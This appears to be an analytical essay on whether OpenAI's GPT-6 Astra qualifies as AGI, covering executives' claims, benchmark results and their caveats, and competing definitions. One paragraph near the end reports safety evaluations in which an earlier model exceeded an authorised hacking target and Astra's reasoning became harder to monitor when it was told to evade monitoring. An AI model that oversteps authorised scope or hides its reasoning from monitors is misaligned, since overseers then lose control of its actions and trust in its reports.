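According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters at the launch briefing that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". He left users to decide for themselves and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes a firmer remark from him: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

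He was vaguer elsewhere. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once predicted, and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said he thought most people's threshold for AGI would fall somewhere between the previous model and the next one. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report from The New Stack quoted by Siegler.

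His colleagues gave different answers. Huxiu reports that about a week before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he'd call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, put OpenAI 80% of the way to AGI, but nobody can check that figure without knowing what the remaining 20% consists of. OpenAI's written announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned" but did not call it an AGI.

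Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September. In the same post he credited Astra and promised 400,000 more GPUs, the chips Nvidia sells for training and running AI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

Huang had made a similar claim before. In March he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had already achieved AGI, but that time Fridman had supplied a test. According to Fortune, Fridman asked whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. That is an odd measure of general intelligence, but it can be checked. TechSpot adds that on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain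 tasks, though ability limited to certain tasks is not general intelligence.

Gary Marcus answered Huang's September post within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, tried to supply the missing evidence by comparing what was known about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed for general intelligence, starting with Alan Turing's imitation game in 1950. It concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

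Astra comes closest to a pass with its score of 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize itself doesn't treat as proof of AGI. The AGI Society also lists Astra's scores on benchmarks in mathematics, programming and office work, but those benchmarks have no pass mark for AGI.

The AGI Society cites only evidence from earlier GPT models for two of the oldest proposals, the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. A stronger successor would probably do at least as well, but a newer model trained to be more open about being a machine, for example, would be worse at passing for a person. In discussing the Navier–Stokes proof, the AGI Society itself warns against crediting Astra with what other models have done.

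Other tests on the list would require Astra to do something nobody has reported it doing:

- Steve Wozniak's coffee test asks a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.
- The robot student test asks it to enrol at a university and earn a degree alongside people.
- Nils Nilsson's employment test asks it to do the jobs that people are paid to do.
- José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's "anytime" test would put it in a long series of automatically generated environments. They designed the test to suit agents of any speed and any level of intelligence.

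OpenAI's announcement contains no results for any of the four tests. The first needs a robot, and the second would take years unless the university let the system finish early. The employment test is the closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and the company could at least begin it with desk jobs.

### Astra's results outside ARC-AGI

OpenAI published scores for Astra on several dozen benchmarks, with results for rival models on many of them. This selection runs from the highest score to the lowest:

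| Benchmark | Field | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | advanced science questions | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts online | 91.5% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | programming with text commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
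| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | professional work | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |

The table's scores alone don't show that Astra has a jagged profile, brilliant at mathematics and poor at office work, because each benchmark's designers decide how hard to make it. For example, two of the cybersecurity benchmarks OpenAI reported, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one and 42.4% on the other, a slightly wider gap than the one between its FrontierMath and AutomationBench scores.

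Models can also score higher on a benchmark if they saw its questions during training. OpenAI worried that this might have happened with ExploitBench, so it built another version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, so the improvement between models was real, even though Astra's perfect score on the original was not a reliable measure of skill.

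A claim of generality needs a comparison with people, but OpenAI gave no human scores for the benchmarks in the table. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench could be higher or lower than a typical office worker's score. Astra's poor counting in Su and colleagues' study is better evidence that its abilities are uneven, because people had answered the same questions correctly.

The OSWorld figure needs particular care because it comes from a subset of tasks that work offline and counts partly finished work. If every task had ten steps, a system that always completed the first seven and then got stuck would score 70% without finishing a single task.

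The scores in the first column may not all come from one configuration of Astra. OpenAI reports the best result at any level of reasoning effort for each test, so the best mathematics score may come from a different setting than the best office software score. Someone who wants to show that a single system is general would fix the settings before running all the tests.

Computer use matters more than the other results because it was where Brockman came closest to an argument. He told Stratechery that, until now, an AI could use a piece of software only if somebody had written a connector for it, and plenty of software had no way to connect. A model that works from the screen, with a mouse and keyboard, can try almost anything an office worker does. This is a good reason to think that Astra's breadth has increased, but a weaker reason to think that it has crossed a threshold, because GPT-5.6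 Sol could already do most of the same work. Astra scored only seven points higher than Sol on OSWorld. The clearer gain was in speed, as Astra took about 40 minutes per task compared with Sol's 75.

Astra also may not have been the most capable model available. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2 and three Anthropic models between 62.1 and 65.7. If Astra's general test results qualify it as an AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 probably qualifies too.

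Later models have made it even harder to single out GPT-6 Astra. By mid-November, models from Anthropic and Google had nearly matched its best score on ARC-AGI-3, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more consistent on Humanity's First Exam. If the claim was premature in September, it was less so by December, but a test of easy questions can't show whether a model is good at difficult work.

### Already here, not yet, or impossible to say

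Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived several years before Brockman and Huang said it did. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word, but he considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains access to every other ability. Human brains separate language from reasoning, since people who lose their speech through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate the two so cleanly, and that they can call on other software where they are weak.

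His argument establishes breadth but little about depth. He accepts this because he treats the level of intelligence as a separate question and complains that people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. But if the chatbots of 2023 were AGIs, Astra's release did not start a new era.

Todd argued early in 2026 that current models met none of the four most prominent definitions of AGI. Three of these are Google DeepMind's Competent level, the ten-part score and the definition in OpenAI's charter. The fourth comes from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who requires an AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks. To apply the charter's definition, Todd asked whether an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job.

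Todd also considered a common reply, that the raw intelligence is already there and only the software around it is missing. He thought some of the gaps were in the models' own skills. Even if they weren't, he argued, nobody has an AGI until somebody has built the missing software. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support the claim that the raw intelligence is already there for one kind of task, since a different harness removed nearly all of its errors. They also show that the missing software can be built quickly.

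Todd's other objection is that if companies use the term AGI for systems that fall short of it, the public may conclude that AGI has arrived and not much has happened. People care about AGI because a machine that could do nearly everything a person can might act like a vast new workforce and speed up science and growth. This objection is a reason to use the term sparingly, but it is not evidence about what Astra can do.

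Astra has dealt with some of the weaknesses on Todd's list. One was that models were poor at judging how confident to be. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing career. The earlier model worked for more than 13 minutes and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to move into. A competent designer would ask this too, but OpenAI picked the example, and one case doesn't show how often Astra asks when it should.

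Learning from experience is more disputed. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can now keep notes when its context window fills up and search earlier parts of the work for anything the notes missed. When his interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, Brockman said that whether memory sits in the model's weights or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard searchable stores as a workaround. An employer would probably side with Brockman if the notes worked well enough, but neither Codex nor ARC-AGI-3 has shown whether they do after months on a job.

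Two pioneers of AGI research, Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, told Musser that something else was missing. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first complaint is odd, because human-level intelligence wouldn't require Astra to do anything Goertzel can't. Bach objected that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet. He expects such a system to be more compact than people and to learn better from less data. This is close to Chollet's view of intelligence, but people would fail Bach's standard because he sets it above the human level.

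Marcus raised a more practical difficulty in comments quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread. He noted that enthusiasts had received early access to Astra while sceptics had not, and predicted that the excitement would fade as it had before. He added that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Huxiu, which is more sympathetic to Astra, agrees about who received access. Almost all its favourable examples came from early testers or OpenAI's partners, and one of OpenAI's clips condensed an operation lasting nearly three minutes into 15 seconds. ARC Prize's results are the main exception, because outsiders ran that test.

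The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is "general". In the same article, Rebecca Johnson rejected the claim about Astra because it moved too quickly from results on particular tests to a conclusion about a whole era.

The third position, that the line blurs as AI approaches it, is Brockman's own. He said that OpenAI's founders had expected a moment everyone would recognise, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He may well be right, because abilities that people acquire together have arrived in machines years apart. But a blurred line makes it harder to justify announcing that a particular model has crossed it. It is also an odd reason for leaving out a definition, since a definition is more necessary when a term is vague.

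### What each scheme would conclude

Forrester, a consultancy, is one of the few organisations to have judged Astra by criteria it published beforehand. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools, and it predicted four stages. Forrester now places Astra at the first, "competent AGI". Astra met the tool-building criterion by writing its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3's games. It learned during a session but kept nothing afterwards, which Forrester counts as just enough to meet the learning criterion. Collaboration was its weakest area, because it doesn't adapt to a colleague over months.

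Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria first. But its "competent AGI" only has to work within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general". The label is also easy to confuse with Google DeepMind's Competent AGI, which is much more demanding.

The table applies the main schemes to the evidence on GPT-6 Astra. "Not tested" means nobody has published a result from the scheme's own procedure, or the scheme has no procedure.

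| Scheme | What would count as AGI | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's argument | handling a very wide range of topics and tasks | yes, like the chatbots of 2023 |
| Forrester's stages | stage 1 of 4 | yes, narrowly |
| Google DeepMind's Levels | Competent: the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | not tested; Genewein and colleagues judged current models to be below it |
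| Ten-part score | 100% | not tested; long-term memory is the likeliest obstacle |
| Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles | no AGI threshold, but one faculty below the human median rules out human-level generality | not tested |
| OECD scales | level 5 on all nine, as a suggested benchmark | not rated; Astra alone has no body, so it couldn't qualify |
| ARC-AGI-3 | no score counts as AGI | as efficient as a typical successful player, with the adapter |
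| OpenAI's charter | outperforming people at most economically valuable work | not tested |
| OpenAI's five stages | no stage has the name | not tested; its mathematics fits part of stage 4 |
| AI Futures Project's milestones | no milestone has the name; the fourth requires matching top experts at virtually everything cognitive | not tested |
| Tong test | high levels in five abilities and in values | not tested |
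| AI-45° trustworthiness levels | no AGI threshold | not tested |
| Metaculus's weak and full questions | passing all four tests in one system | not demonstrated |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | eight of ten, as strong evidence | not yet judged |

Astra clearly qualifies as AGI only under the two schemes that demand the least skill. It can't be classified under most of the others, so the evidence supports neither the claim that it is AGI nor a confident denial. The ten-part score would be the quickest to complete, since its slowest tests take about a week. A zero for memory would be enough to rule Astra out under that definition, whatever its other scores.

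There is little evidence, even indirect, on whether Astra meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. Huxiu mentions a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This is only slight evidence against the idea that AI can already manage a business. Huxiu doesn't say that the AI was Astra, and many new shops with human managers also lose money.

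OpenAI did publish some evidence on trustworthiness, which the Chinese scales include. It gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor when it asked the model to evade monitoring, and called the decline serious. A developer deciding how much autonomy to give Astra needs both results, though neither affects how capable it is.

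### Judging the definitions themselves

In June 2026, before Astra's release, Aguilera Briones built a tool for evaluating definitions of AGI. A user first scores a definition on five criteria for its fitness to settle public disputes, which is meant to expose the choices that the definition leaves unstated. The user then audits the people behind the definition, asking who wrote it, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result and who may revise it.

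Aguilera Briones sorted the prominent definitions into five families according to what qualifies as an achievement under each, and added a sixth position under which nothing qualifies. The test case was a simplified version of the claim that AGI has arrived, namely that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

| Family | What it counts | Verdict on the claim |
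|---|---|---|
| Performance | tasks done well | can be certified |
| Economic | human work replaced | undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Capability scale | a position on an ordered scheme of abilities | not certified |
| Psychometric | a profile of mental abilities | not certified |
| Skill acquisition | efficiency at learning | not certified |
| Deflationary | nothing | refuses a yes-or-no answer |

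The claim holds under only one family of criteria. Aguilera Briones explains that it sounds stronger because it combines an easy requirement, "many" tasks, with the phrase "well-educated adult", which suggests a demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase, but they require a system to pass tests in all ten of their components, and the claim includes no such requirement.

One person chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and Aguilera Briones accepts that the instrument needs independent users before it can be considered validated. The "one family only" result also depends on how many families the definitions are divided into, since splitting the performance family in two could have produced two successes. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so a new trial with Astra's results might produce a different result for the skill-acquisition family.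 The finding is best read as a worked example of how one claim can get several answers, not as a five-to-one vote against AGI.

The paper's prediction about the dispute has held up better so far. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that competent speakers never stop disagreeing about certain words, such as "art", because the words both describe a thing and praise it. If "intelligence" is partly a word of this kind, better models won't end the argument. Huxiu argues that a real AGI would have convinced the doubters, so the scale of the disagreement proves that Astra isn't one. That inference fails if people are using different definitions, because they can agree on all of Astra's scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

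The audit is easier to apply to September's announcements than the scoring is. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition and sells Astra, while Huang sells the chips that run it, and neither appointed anyone to certify the claim. Forrester wrote and applied its own criteria, and offered clients guidance sessions on the result. This doesn't make them wrong, but the public has only their word for it. Aguilera Briones is most concerned about governments that adopt a definition from abroad, and calls a country's ability to contest, certify and revise one "definitional sovereignty". If a legislature made a legal duty begin "when AGI arrives", it would need to name its own certifier. Otherwise, a company's press briefing could be the only evidence that the duty had begun.
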